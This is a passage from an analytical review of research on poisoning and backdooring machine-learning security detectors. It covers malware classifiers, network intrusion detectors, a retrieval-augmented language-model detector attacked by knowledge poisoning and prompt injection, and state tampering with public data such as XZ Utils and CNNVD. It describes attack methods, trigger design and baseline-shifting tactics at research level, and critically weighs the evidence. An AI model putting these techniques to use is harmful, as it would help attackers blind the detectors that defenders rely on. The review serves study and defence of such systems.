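The neural network was harder to poison. With 16-feature triggers and a poisoning rate of 1%, it caught 34–37% of malware marked with the more unusual triggers and 11% of malware marked with one designed to blend in. Detection fell below 1% only with 128-feature triggers. Raising the poisoning rate didn't reliably help the attacker. With one type of 16-feature trigger, the network caught 21% of marked malware at a rate of 0.5% but 54% at 2%.

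Blending triggers had another advantage against the network, because the stranger triggers often made the clean network classify benign programs as malicious. If the engines that supply the labels also classified the planted files as malicious, those files would enter the training set as malware and the attack would fail.

### What happens when the attacker is weaker

The table shows how much marked malware the detector still caught as Severi and colleagues placed more realistic limits on the attacker. A substitute model is one the attacker trains because they cannot access the real one.

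| Limits on the attacker | Detector | Poisoning rate | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 8-feature trigger | Decision trees | 1% | 2.8% |
| 17 editable features | Decision trees | 1% | 55.8% |
| 17 editable features | Neural network | 1% | 41.0% |
| 17 editable features, substitute model | Decision trees | 1% | 54.5% |
| 17 editable features, substitute model | Neural network | 1% | 56.8% |
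| 17 editable features, can only query the model | Decision trees | 1% | 44.6% |
| 17 editable features, substitute model, a fifth of the data, blending trigger | Decision trees | 1% | About 89% |
| The same limits | Decision trees | 4% | About 60% |

Keeping the model secret gave little protection. In a separate test with no limit on features, a 16-feature trigger designed using the neural network cut the decision trees' detection of marked malware by about 82 percentage points. Keeping most of the training data secret hardly helped either. An attacker with a fifth of the data did only about 4 points worse than one with all of it. Much of a vendor's data also comes from sources that others can use.

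The need to produce working files was a much greater obstacle. When Severi and colleagues used only the 17 features they could safely edit in Windows programs, the decision trees detected about half of the marked malware, up from almost none. Missing half is still a serious failure for a security product, but an attacker could no longer count on any particular file getting through. According to the study, raising the poisoning rate to 2%, which takes 12,000 planted files instead of 6,000, made up for this restriction when attacking the decision trees.

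The figures for the restricted attackers are rough. An attacker who could only query the model reduced detection to 44.6%, while one with full access reduced it only to 55.8%, even though the study describes the query-only attacker as slightly weaker. The results come from different experiments, so a ten-point gap between two rows may mean little.

All these attackers also knew which features the detector used. Some features are easy to guess from the format of a Windows program, but a vendor's full list is usually secret. Severi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave attacks by people without such knowledge to future work.

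They also tested their tool on real programs, trying to mark 100 benign and 100 malicious files with each of two triggers. It failed on a quarter to a third of them, mostly because the files were already larger than the size the trigger required. Every benign program it marked still got a benign verdict from an isolated test environment, and scans by two conventional antivirus engines did not change any of their labels. Only 61–66% of the marked malware still behaved maliciously. An attacker can replace benign files that don't work, but may have only one piece of malware to protect.

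The method also worked on other file types. With 1.5% poison, a detector for PDF documents caught an average of 21% of marked malicious files, though results varied widely at lower poison rates. With 2% poison, an Android detector caught 43%. The attackers changed the Android apps only by adding to the permissions and hardware each app declares.

### Which harmless files carry the trigger

Utomo and colleagues repeated the attack on newer data, 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024, with 1% poison and 19 editable features. When they put the trigger in randomly chosen benign files, the rare-value method succeeded against 15.7% of malware, compared with 77.7% on the 2018 data. The blending method succeeded against 7.2%.

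They then put the trigger in benign files whose features resembled those of malware. Success on the newer data rose to 99.1% for rare values and 72.3% for the blending trigger. This is probably because the detector can recognize an ordinary benign file without the trigger but has difficulty classifying one that resembles malware, so it learns to use the trigger as a clue.

In this experiment, 1% meant 2,080 files, and Utomo and colleagues changed the files' recorded feature values rather than the programs themselves. A real attacker would have to collect or write thousands of harmless programs that resemble malware but that the engines still pass.

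Xin and colleagues found that an attacker may be able to plant chosen files in a malware detector's training set. They altered real benign programs, without changing what the programs were meant to do, until a detector that reads raw bytes gave them high malware scores. Then they added a trigger to the files and used them to update the detector. The attacker didn't know the model's internal workings but could query it and see its scores.

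With 320 planted files (1% of the training data), a trigger in unaltered programs got only 5.5% of malware past the MalConv network. Putting the trigger in altered programs raised this to 73.0% or 65.4%, depending on how they were altered. The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points. A later version of the network let through only about 14%. These rates include any malware with the trigger that the clean detector would have missed, so the backdoor itself may account for slightly less.

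Xin and colleagues submitted 200 of the altered programs to VirusTotal to check how they would be labeled. An average of about 0.5 engines flagged each file, and only 1% of the files had five or more detections. When the researchers instead used material from actual malware to make benign programs look suspicious, 97% had at least five detections, and the attack also stopped working. The planted files therefore have to look suspicious to the trained detector but not to the engines that label them. Bi-Iocane exploits a similar difference between engines and trained detectors, but does so to produce wrong labels.

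The evidence that the altered programs still run is weaker. A standard tool could read all 2,000 altered programs it was given as valid Windows programs, but Xin and colleagues did not run them. They argued that running them was unnecessary because the changes should not affect behavior. Severi and colleagues made similar assumptions about their own edits, but at least a third of their marked malware no longer behaved maliciously.

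### Protecting one malware family

Most attackers don't need a backdoor that works for all malware, because they have little reason to protect anyone's work but their own. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) start from this observation in *Jigsaw Puzzle*. A universal backdoor also changes the model more, which makes it easier to find. One method for detecting backdoored models usually detected the blending attack from the 2021 study but did little better than chance against Jigsaw Puzzle.

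Programs in a malware family tend to share characteristics because the same people wrote them or reused the same code. Jigsaw Puzzle looks for a trigger that works only together with those characteristics, like a missing piece that fits one puzzle. Let T be the attacker's own malware, R all other malware and B benign apps, each with the trigger added. The method looks for a trigger m that minimizes

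λ₁L(T) + λ₂L(R) + λ₃L(B) + λ₄|m|.

Each L measures how far the model's output is from the answer the attacker wants, which is benign for T, malicious for R and benign for B. The last term, |m|, counts the features in the trigger, and the λ weights set the relative importance of the terms. The trigger and the poisoned model depend on each other, so the method improves each in turn on the attacker's own practice model. The attacker then adds only benign apps with the finished trigger to the victim's training data.

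The experiments used 149,534 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious apps from 400 families. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 100 planted apps. The attack success rate was the share of marked malware that the poisoned model classified as benign, counting only malware that the clean model detected. The rate ranged from 74% to 98% across the ten families tested.

The attack was less consistent at limiting the backdoor to the chosen malware family. With a trigger made for the Leadbolt family, the detector passed 93% of Leadbolt samples carrying the trigger as benign, compared with 9% of other malware carrying it. With a trigger made for Cussul, it passed 92% of Cussul samples and 66% of other malware. Cussul has much in common with other families, so it was hard to find a trigger that helped only Cussul. This may not matter much to the attacker, since other malware authors don't know the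 trigger, but a broader backdoor could be easier to discover.

Yang and colleagues tested weaker attackers on three of the families. When the attacker had a tenth of the training data, the success rates were 95%, 75% and 49%. When the attacker's practice model differed in size from the victim's, they stayed at 90% or above. Having caught a family before also gave the defender little protection. Even when the defender trained on two-thirds of the family's existing samples with correct labels, at least 88% of marked samples still passed.

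They also limited the trigger to the 2,171 of 10,000 features that they could add using pieces of code from benign apps. Each piece of code tends to change other features too, and the researchers included those side effects. The attack's success rates for the three families were 93%, 79% and 92%. The restriction therefore reduced success much less than the 17-feature limit had for Windows programs, perhaps partly because the attacker had far more features to choose from. Collecting the code took 144 hours on an ordinary server, but an attacker would need to do this only once.

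### Protecting a single file

In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) narrow the target to one file. They argue that a vendor can easily test a few samples from every malware family after each retraining, and would notice if a whole family began to pass as benign. When they tested this check, it detected about 99% of attacks on families. But a vendor can't test for an attack on a single file without having that file.

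The trigger is a small set of extra sections, which do not affect how a program runs. The researchers selected the benign EMBER files most similar to a target malware sample, added the sections to those files and to the target, and retrained the detector. They repeated this for 100 malware samples from each of 234 families.

The attack needed an average poisoning rate of 7.5% for a neural network and 8.7% for decision trees to stop the detector from catching any of the targets. Halving the detection rate required 3.7% and 4.1%, respectively. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The researchers also added the trigger to several real WannaCry files, and detectors trained on data with 8% poison missed them.

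These rates are very high. In EMBER's training set, 8.7% is about 52,000 files, all benign, or more than a sixth of the benign half. With 1% poison, the 2021 attack with 17 editable features hid about 44% of marked malware from the decision trees. Shapira and colleagues report that their method did 16% better than that attack at a poisoning rate of 4%, but their figures suggest that their method needs several times as much poison as the 2021 attack to hide about half of its targets.

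The attack may also not be specific to one file. The detector still caught other malware without the trigger, as it would with any successful backdoor. The study does not report whether the detector would also have missed other malware with the same extra sections, which is the test that Jigsaw Puzzle was designed for. "Single file" may therefore describe how the attacker uses the trigger better than what the detector has learned.

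Shapira and colleagues discuss two ways to deliver so many files. The attacker could upload them directly to a scanning service, but complete success would take a few million files, sent from many computers to avoid attention. Alternatively, the attacker could contribute code containing the trigger to a widely used public library. Software companies would build the library into their programs, and other people would upload those programs as they normally would. The files would then be real products from many unconnected sources.

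An attacker who uses the library route can't choose which programs will carry the trigger. When the researchers used randomly chosen benign files to represent this case, the attack still worked but needed more poison. They added the sections to the files directly and did not test whether a library could carry such a trigger into finished programs, or whether its maintainers would accept the code. They think a large company or a state could manage it.

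### Detectors that keep retraining

Frequent retraining gives attackers regular opportunities to plant files, but they must also contend with whatever system chooses the new training data. Yang and colleagues tested poisoning on the same combination of classifier and drift detector as in their evasion experiments. The attacker again knew a tenth of the original training data, but now planted benign Windows files containing a trigger. The vendor labeled these files correctly and retrained both models.

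Against the classifier alone, the poison raised the share of marked malware that evaded detection by at most about 8 percentage points. When the trigger could change each feature by up to a quarter of its range, 77.7% of marked malware passed the clean classifier, and 85.5% passed after the vendor trained on 1,000 planted files. When the trigger could use the full range, all of the marked malware passed with or without the poison.

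Planting more files sometimes reduced the attacker's success against the classifier and drift detector together. The drift detectors in these tests relied on a network that compresses each file's features to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original features. It can do this well only if it maps different files to different points. Planting more files crowded the area around the typical benign file, and the network moved files with the trigger further out. In one setup, their average distance from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of planted files rose from 100 to 1,000. The drift detector was then more likely to send malware with the trigger to an analyst. A larger network, which had more room, did not move these files outward on the Windows data.

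Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz studied a more general attack in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (May 2026). The attacker wanted a retrained detector to miss more malware overall, without using a trigger. The attacker lacked the defender's model and private training data, but knew roughly which features the model used and had public data from the same kind of source. With this knowledge and data, the attacker trained a substitute model of a different type and altered real malware to look more benign to that substitute.

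The researchers then added the altered malware to the defender's training data. The detector's performance stayed stable when they labeled the malware correctly as malicious, but when they labeled it as benign, detection of malware fell from 94.7% to 86.0% at a poisoning rate of 2.85%. The damage therefore depended on wrong labels, which the researchers supplied themselves. Unlike the other attacks in this section, this one would require the attacker to fool whoever does the labeling.

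The most harmful files were those the attacker had changed least. The changes led the substitute model to reclassify only 2.9% of them from malicious to benign. More heavily altered files made up 5–7% of the training data but reduced detection only to about 93%. Presumably, a file that still closely resembles malware does more harm under a benign label because it contradicts what the detector has learned from real malware.

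Even the drop to 86.0% overstates how much worse the detector had become at telling malware from benign files. After retraining, its threshold for calling a file malicious rose from 0.60 to 0.79, and its false-positive rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. A measure of how well it ranked malware above benign files, regardless of threshold, barely changed and still rounded to 0.992. The poisoning had mostly made the detector flag fewer files. A vendor that noticed could probably recover much of the lost detection by lowering the threshold, though this would also cause more false alarms.

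The study also covers less than its title suggests. It used a reduced set of 12,500 files and retrained the detector only once. Dolejš and colleagues leave repeated poisoning over many updates to future work, so the experiment can't show whether a vendor's regular retraining would let small effects accumulate or dilute old poison with new data.

### The attacks compared

The table gives one main result from each study. "Passes" means that the poisoned detector calls the malware benign.

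| Study | What the attacker knows | Poisoning rate | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues | Features, model and training data; can edit 17 features | 1% (6,000 files) | Any marked Windows malware | 44% passes the decision trees |
| Utomo and colleagues | Features, model and training data; picks malware-like benign files | 1% (2,080 files) | Any marked Windows malware | 99% passes, with changes to feature values only |
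| Xin and colleagues | The detector's scores | 1% (320 files) | Any marked Windows malware | 73% passes one network, 14% a newer one |
| Yang and colleagues (Jigsaw Puzzle) | Features, model and training data | 0.1% (about 100 apps) | One Android malware family | 74–98% of the family passes |
| Shapira and colleagues | Features and benign files, but not the model | 7.5–8.7% (45,000–52,000 files) | A single marked file | The file passes |
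| Yang and colleagues (drift detection) | Features and a tenth of the data | About 3% (1,000 files) | Any marked Windows malware | 85.5% passes, compared with 77.7% without poison |
| Dolejš and colleagues | Similar features and public data | 2.85%, labeled falsely | Malware in general | Detection falls from 94.7% to 86.0% |

All of these results come from laboratory tests on research models, and none of the studies planted files in a vendor's training set. The number of planted files ranges from about 100 to more than 50,000, and the smaller numbers are partly due to smaller training sets.

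As with Bi-Iocane, success probably depends more on the number of similar files than on the size of the whole training set. A pattern that almost no legitimate program has might need far less than 1% poison. The experiments with malware-like files also suggest this, because changing which files carried the trigger raised success from 16% to 99% without adding any poison. Nobody has tested this on a training set as large as a vendor's, so the number of files needed to poison a commercial detector is unknown.

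## Poisoning detectors of network attacks

To poison a malware detector, an attacker has to get files into a vendor's collection. But intrusion detection systems often learn from the network they monitor, so an attacker may only have to send traffic across that network during training.

### From packets to flow records

A busy network carries too much traffic to store in full, so monitoring software usually condenses the packets of each connection into a flow record. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) used records from Zeek, a popular monitoring tool. Each record gives the addresses and ports at both ends, the protocol, the start time and duration, the packets and bytes sent in each direction, and whether the connection opened and closed normally.

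Detectors often combine several records into one training example. In this study, an example covered one internal computer's connections on one destination port over 30 seconds. Its features included the number of connections and the total, minimum and maximum number of packets. Three connections with 2, 5 and 40 packets would give a total of 47 and a maximum of 40. An attacker who can only add connections can raise the total and maximum but can't lower them.

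Some detectors learn from flows labeled, for example, "botnet" or "benign". Anomaly detectors need no examples of attacks because they learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it. NIDES, an early system from the research institute SRI, kept a profile of normal behavior for each user, group and remote computer. *IDSForge* (2026) trained on a single day of benign traffic and scored 97.55%, on the same combined measure as before, in a test that included attacks from the rest of the week. Daily updates with new benign flows raised the score to 99.65%.

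### How a baseline moves

Networks change, so a detector that never updated its model of normal traffic would produce more and more false alarms. But each update lets an attacker shift that model slightly.

Suppose a link normally carries 100 units of traffic an hour, and the detector raises an alarm at 20% above the previous week's average. An attacker wants to send a flood that brings the total to 170. The flood would set off the alarm in the first week, so the attacker adds a little traffic and waits.

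| Week | Alarm threshold | Total traffic, including the attacker's | Next week's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 115 | 138 |
| 2 | 138 | 130 | 156 |
| 3 | 156 | 150 | 180 |

In the fourth week, the flood stays below the threshold of 180. The attacker has never set off an alarm.

Most detectors give older data some weight. If m is the old average, x the newest week's traffic and w the weight on the newest week, the new average is

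m′ = (1 − w)m + wx.

The table uses w = 1. With w = 0.1, the first week's extra traffic would raise the average only from 100 to 101.5 and the threshold from 120 to 121.8. The attack would take much longer, but the detector would also take longer to adapt to a legitimate change, such as a new backup system.

Some detectors store old examples and mix them into each later round of training so that the model does not forget them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that corrupting this store once affects every later update. The attacker then doesn't have to keep sending poisoned examples.

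### Worm signatures and slow floods

An early attack on learned network defenses targeted Polygraph, a system that generated signatures for worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. Polygraph collected suspicious connections and looked for strings of bytes they shared. A worm can vary most of its bytes from copy to copy, but usually not the few it needs to break in, so these made a good signature.

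*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) proposed a worm that sends a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy shares some random strings with that copy but lacks the bytes essential to the attack. The signature generator Polygraph gave priority to shared strings that were rare in ordinary traffic, so it matched each copy with its decoy and produced signatures that would not recognize the next copy. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope when 80% of the suspicious connections were irrelevant, but in simulations it failed when 50% were decoys designed by the attacker.

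Soon afterwards, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied gradual poisoning in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. Their target was a detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. The detector measured the volume on every link and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the four strongest patterns in which the volumes rose and fell together. It raised an alarm when these patterns left too much of the traffic unexplained. The attacker added highly variable traffic along the route of a planned flood, so that the detector learned this variation as one of its normal patterns.

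On data from Abilene, a backbone with 12 sites, the unpoisoned detector missed 4% of floods. After the attacker had increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% for a week, the detector missed twice as many, and with a 10% increase it missed 24%. The slower version, called Boiling Frog, gave the attacker a 50% chance of evasion after increases of 5% a week for three weeks. A follow-up, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, found that going slowly greatly reduced the amount of traffic the attacker had to add and took only moderately longer. The group then developed a defense, in *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009).

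The attacker in the Abilene experiments controlled one of the sites where traffic enters the backbone, which few outsiders could do. Other kinds of anomaly detector may also be harder to poison. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) suggests that neural networks that monitor industrial control systems resist this kind of poisoning better than models in other fields.

### Turning a trigger into real connections

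Severi and Boboila's group tried to plant a backdoor in a classifier trained on labeled network flows. As in Severi's earlier work on malware, the attacker could not choose the labels. The attacker could only add traffic, and it had to consist of connections that a real network could carry.

The attacker begins with a small collection of similar traffic and picks the eight features that best separate malicious examples from benign ones. For each feature, the attacker chooses a high value from the malicious traffic, because adding connections can raise counts and totals. The attacker then finds the recorded malicious example closest to these values and uses the unbroken run of connections that produced it as the trigger. Because these connections happened in that order, their fields are consistent with one another. Software under the attacker's control repeats them amid benign traffic while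 the detector is collecting training data, and malware can repeat them later to pass as benign.

The main test used recordings of a botnet, a group of infected computers under one person's control, on a university network. The attack success rate was the share of malicious examples with the trigger that the poisoned model classified as benign, counting only those that a clean model had classified correctly. Against decision trees, the rate was up to 70% with 0.1% poison and 95% with 1%. A neural network was generally more resistant. The models' scores on clean traffic fell by less than 0.04 on average, and a standard anomaly detector was very poor at picking out the poisoned examples.

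Preventing the attacker from querying the detector would not have helped much. Using a simple decision tree trained on the attacker's own data to choose features worked at least as well, on average, as querying the detector many times.

The choice of features made a much larger difference. When a second neural network compressed blocks of 100 connections into its own features, the attack's success rate was only 6.6% with 1% poison, and only 63.4% even with 10% poison. The trigger also had to fill half of each block.

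The attack works only if the poison keeps its benign label, which is less certain than it was for the harmless programs in the malware experiments. The basic trigger consists of connections copied from botnet traffic, so a labeling process that recognized them would label the poison malicious. Severi and colleagues also developed a version that generates less conspicuous connections, but they acknowledge that some of these might be impossible under the rules of TCP, the protocol that most connections use.

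### A backdoor from about 130 flows

A study from the defense company Thales reports a far lower poisoning rate. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, implanted backdoors in a neural network by altering as little as 0.001% of its training data. They trained on 80% of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with over 16 million flows, so they altered about 130 of roughly 13 million training flows. The exact number is probably somewhat lower, because they first removed invalid records.

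The table shows their results for brute-force attacks, in which an attacker tries many passwords. The attack success rate here is the share of triggered attack flows that the model classified as benign. The flow counts are estimates based on the size of the dataset.

| Poisoning rate | Approximate number of flows | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 130 | 28% |
| 0.002% | 260 | 79% |
| 0.005% | 640 | 100% |
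| 0.01% | 1,300 | 100% |

For this type of attack, a backdoor planted at the headline poisoning rate of 0.001% fails most of the time. A reliable one takes about five times as much poison, which is still very little. Triggers based on timing, such as the total time between packets, worked best at low rates, while those based on packets per second generally needed more poison. Changing two features together was more effective, and one pair came close to 100% success even at the lowest rates tested. Some of that success may be ordinary evasion, because clean models in the study also often misclassified traffic after a change to a single feature. But evasion can't explain the rise from 28% to 100% in the table, since only the amount of poison changed.

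Spelter and colleagues assume an attacker with limited control over the training data and no access to the model's internals. The experiment changed numbers in existing records without generating any traffic, so "limited control" in practice means being able to edit the dataset. In real traffic, most of these numbers can't change one at a time. Packets per second, for example, is the number of packets divided by the duration, so changing only one of the three would make the record inconsistent.

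In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) call direct changes to flow records unrealistic. In their experiments, they used only features an attacker can easily control by changing packets, such as the time-to-live, a counter that the sender sets. But their attacker also has to change labels, which they suggest someone could do by uploading a poisoned dataset to a public site such as Zenodo or Kaggle, imitating the site of a genuine dataset, or bribing a company that labels data.

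An attacker with that kind of access could edit any number in the file, so the Thales assumption is reasonable for someone who supplies the dataset. The difficulty comes later, when the attacker has to produce the trigger in live traffic without spoiling the attack. Spelter and colleagues did not test this step. (They also propose a way of finding and removing such backdoors.)

### Cruder poison in data from connected devices

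Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, studied poisoning that makes a detector worse overall instead of planting a backdoor. On three datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices such as cameras and industrial sensors, they compared four methods: changing labels, adding extreme values, making malicious records resemble benign ones, and adding artificial outliers.

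Wrong labels did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 40%, and artificial outliers did the least. Disguising malicious records as benign mattered mainly in CICIoT2023 and hardly at all in the other two datasets. Two methods based on decision trees were more robust than a neural network and a linear model.

In the botnet experiment, by contrast, decision trees were easier to backdoor than a neural network. A model that copes well with scattered errors can still learn a consistent pattern that an attacker planted, so a model's tolerance of scattered errors is a poor guide to whether it resists backdoors.

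The size of the damage is also hard to interpret because the study does not report what share of the training data was poisoned. A 40% drop would mean something very different at 1% poison than at 50%. The study's copy of CICIoT2023 has 1,048,575 records, exactly the number of rows that fit below the header in an Excel sheet. The file may have lost its remaining records when someone opened or saved it in a spreadsheet program, which could have changed the mix of attacks.

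### Detectors that look up past traffic

Some newer detectors use a language model that consults a store of labeled examples. The software turns each new flow into a text description, retrieves the most similar past flows and asks the model to classify the new one. An attacker who can write to the store can influence verdicts without waiting for anyone to retrain the model. An attacker could gain that access if the store takes in outside threat feeds or if several security teams share it.

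Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, using a store of 2,000 examples from which the model received five at a time. They planted copies of attack flows labeled as benign, and their defense moved suspicious examples down the list of search results. The score in the table is the same combined measure, averaged over ten types of traffic.

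| Planted examples, relative to the store's size | Score without the defense | Score with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

One or two planted examples changed nothing, because the other examples outweighed them. The defense did not help at 5% poison and slightly reduced performance at higher rates. Apurba and colleagues describe the defended scores as a recovery to between 57% and 100% of clean performance, but at 30% poison the undefended system kept about 62% of clean performance. They acknowledge that moving suspicious examples down the list can also displace useful ones.

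The study also tested prompt injection by adding instructions to a retrieved example. The instructions changed the verdict in 0.6–2.4% of cases when the model also received four clean examples, and in 35–55% when it received only the altered one.

The language-model detector was weak even with clean data. It scored 0.270, while an ordinary decision-tree model scored 0.678 on the same test flows. Apurba and colleagues therefore recommend using their system alongside conventional detectors. A better detector might depend on its store more heavily or less heavily, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much poisoning would harm a system that people would rely on.

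### What old benchmarks can support

Much of this evidence comes from a few public datasets. The Thales study and Severi and Boboila's group both used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which contains ten days of staged traffic. In that traffic, according to *ST-GAT* (2026), 50 machines attacked a simulated organization with 420 computers and 30 servers. The dataset's predecessor, CIC-IDS2017, covers five days. Both are still widely used, although attacks and ordinary traffic have changed a great deal since they were created.

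Both also contain errors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, badly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) traces many of the faults in CIC-IDS2017 to the program that turned its packets into flow records. Other researchers have repaired that program and released corrected versions of the data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) notes that the errors substantially change how well detectors appear to perform. After that study removed duplicates and contradictory records from the corrected CIC-IDS2017, 1.4 million benign flows remained but only 104 web attacks and 36 examples of infiltration.

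Wrong labels make small amounts of poison especially hard to find. If even 0.1% of the Thales training labels were wrong, an auditor looking for the 130 flows in the smallest dose of poison would have to find them among about 13,000 accidentally mislabeled flows. These mistakes probably don't explain the backdoor itself, because the attack succeeded more often as the poison increased.

Staged traffic may also make backdoors easier to plant. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites an analysis of seven popular datasets that found too little variety, among other recurring flaws, and linked these flaws to poor performance on working networks. In uniform data, a trigger value may appear in no clean flow, so no clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. On a real network, backups, faulty equipment and unusual software might produce the same value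 every day, sometimes during attacks that the detector has learned to recognize. The attacker would then need more poison or a more unusual trigger.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that flow classifiers can learn backdoors from a small share of their training data, but the exact percentages should not be applied to a working network. A company that trains on its own traffic is also much less exposed to tampering with public datasets, but attackers could still poison its data gradually.

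All the attacks described here ran on recorded data or in simulation, not against a detector guarding a working network. Høyheim and colleagues write that some attackers are willing and able to poison intrusion detectors, but this is a judgment about capability, not a report of an incident. A real case could easily go unnoticed. Customers complained when Microsoft's product quarantined printer software, whereas a detector with a shifted baseline fails to raise an alarm. Investigators who later found the intrusion would need old copies of the model and its training data to tell poisoning from an ordinary miss.

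## What state attackers can do to public data, and what they have done

Intelligence services write malware, and some also control sources that other people collect data from. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, therefore lists states among the plausible poisoners of public datasets, along with criminals, competitors and insiders. States have tampered with public data, but there is much less evidence that any has corrupted a security classifier this way.

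### What a state has that a criminal group may lack

A state can wait a long time for a poisoning attack to work. One laboratory attack, which hid a single malware file, would need a few million planted files to succeed completely against a vendor. Three million files spread over a year is about 8,200 a day, or 0.4% of what VirusTotal receives. A criminal group could send that many too, but it would have to go a year without any return.

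States can also maintain many identities. Their advantage over criminals is partly one of degree, since the spammers who attacked Gmail's filter evidently had plenty of accounts. But criminals have more difficulty creating identities with a real history, such as a software company with customers and years of ordinary releases.

A government could also order the domestic maker of a popular program to include a harmless pattern in its real releases. Those releases would then enter collections of benign software gathered from customers' computers around the world. No public evidence suggests that a government has done this. Governments can also shape data by suppressing content they dislike. Russian law, for example, restricts dissenting views on some topics, so the text that remains online disproportionately reflects the official position. Partly for this reason, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which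 presents a multilingual language model, applied extra filtering to Russian-language web text.

Finally, a state may have malware worth protecting for years. A criminal whose program is detected can often repack it and keep using it, but an intelligence service may have spent a long time developing a tool and installing it in a few well-defended networks. Backdoors that protect one malware family or one file (instance poisoning) would suit such a service. Hershkovitz adds that poison can lie dormant until a crisis. This is harder if the vendor keeps retraining the detector, because newer files may dilute the poison before the state needs it.

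### Uploads to scanning services

VirusTotal is the most direct channel for poisoning public data. In a white paper on machine learning, Kaspersky reports that somebody has poisoned VirusTotal data with clean files containing features of malware. This resembles the technique that two former employees accused Kaspersky of using. The only other similar incident on record is the mutated ransomware in AVID (2023), and its culprit is unknown. There is no public evidence that a state was behind either incident.

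A state would have a particular reason to be careful about uploading files to VirusTotal, which shares them with paying customers who may include the analysts the state is hiding from. Bi-Iocane, the attack that gets malware labeled benign, requires uploading many near-copies of the malware, so a state that used it to protect a secret tool would reveal the tool to those customers. Planting harmless files with a trigger avoids this problem, but leaves thousands of files with a common pattern in an archive that investigators can search later.

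### XZ Utils and the supply of benign software

Open-source packages are among the easiest legitimate programs for vendors to obtain. The XZ Utils affair of 2024 shows how much access a patient outsider can gain to such a package.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to the volunteer who maintained it. Other accounts with little history complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer to accept help. Jia Tan gained the right to change the code and later to publish releases. In 2023, the same account persuaded a public testing project to switch off a feature in its tests of XZ. With that feature on, the tests might have exposed the hidden code that appeared in two releases in early 2024. The code would have let its owner run commands on many Linux servers.

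Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, disclosed the code on 29 March 2024, before it had reached most stable Linux systems. He had been investigating why remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many security researchers suspected a state because of the attacker's patience and skill, but these are weak evidence for any particular country. Most of the time stamps on Jia Tan's work matched China's time zone and a few matched Eastern Europe's, but anyone can set a computer to a false time zone.

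The hidden code was an attack on servers, and there is no sign that it was meant to influence a classifier. But someone with Jia Tan's access could have added a harmless pattern to the library to use later as a trigger. The pattern would not have slowed anything down, so Freund would have had nothing to investigate. Linux distributors would have spread the library, and a vendor collecting benign Linux software would have had good reason to trust it.

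A working backdoor would still require much more than that. One package contributes few files unless other programs build in its code, and the pattern would then have to survive the build process. It would also have to appear among the features of a detector that the attacker has probably never seen.

### Backdated entries in China's vulnerability database

Vulnerability databases list known flaws in software. Companies use them to decide what to repair first, and a security vendor might use them to train a model that predicts which flaws attackers will exploit.

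The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future found that China's national vulnerability database, CNNVD, listed flaws an average of 13 days after they became public, compared with 33 days for its American counterpart. In November 2017, the company's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* examined flaws that the American database listed quickly and CNNVD listed unusually late. The company concluded that the ministry, China's main civilian intelligence service, was probably checking serious flaws for use in its own operations before CNNVD published them.

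When Recorded Future looked again in February 2018, 267 of the 268 late entries it had identified had been backdated by an average of 57 days, according to its report *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*. One date had moved from 7 June 2017 to 13 April, a day after the American database listed the flaw. The company then found 75 more late entries from the weeks after its original sample ended, and 72 of those had changed too. It had not published a list of them, so the people running the Chinese database must have worked out which entries looked suspicious. A check of some ordinary entries found no changes.

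The evidence of tampering is strong, because Recorded Future had kept screenshots of some old entries and the changes fell almost entirely on the suspicious ones. The motive is less certain. Recorded Future sees no logical explanation except an attempt to hide the ministry's evaluation process, but officials might also have wanted to erase an embarrassing record of slow work, whatever the cause.

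This is the clearest case of a state falsifying public security data, though it was probably aimed at human readers. The false dates could still mislead a model that uses publication delays to predict which flaws an intelligence service is exploiting, because they hide those delays. They could also distort a reconstruction of past attacks. If a company relied on CNNVD and was attacked through the flaw above on 15 May 2017, it would have had no warning, but the altered record suggests that it was warned a month earlier. The false dates would not affect a malware classifier that works from the features of files. No one has reported a security model that learned from them.

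### Buying old web addresses and timing edits

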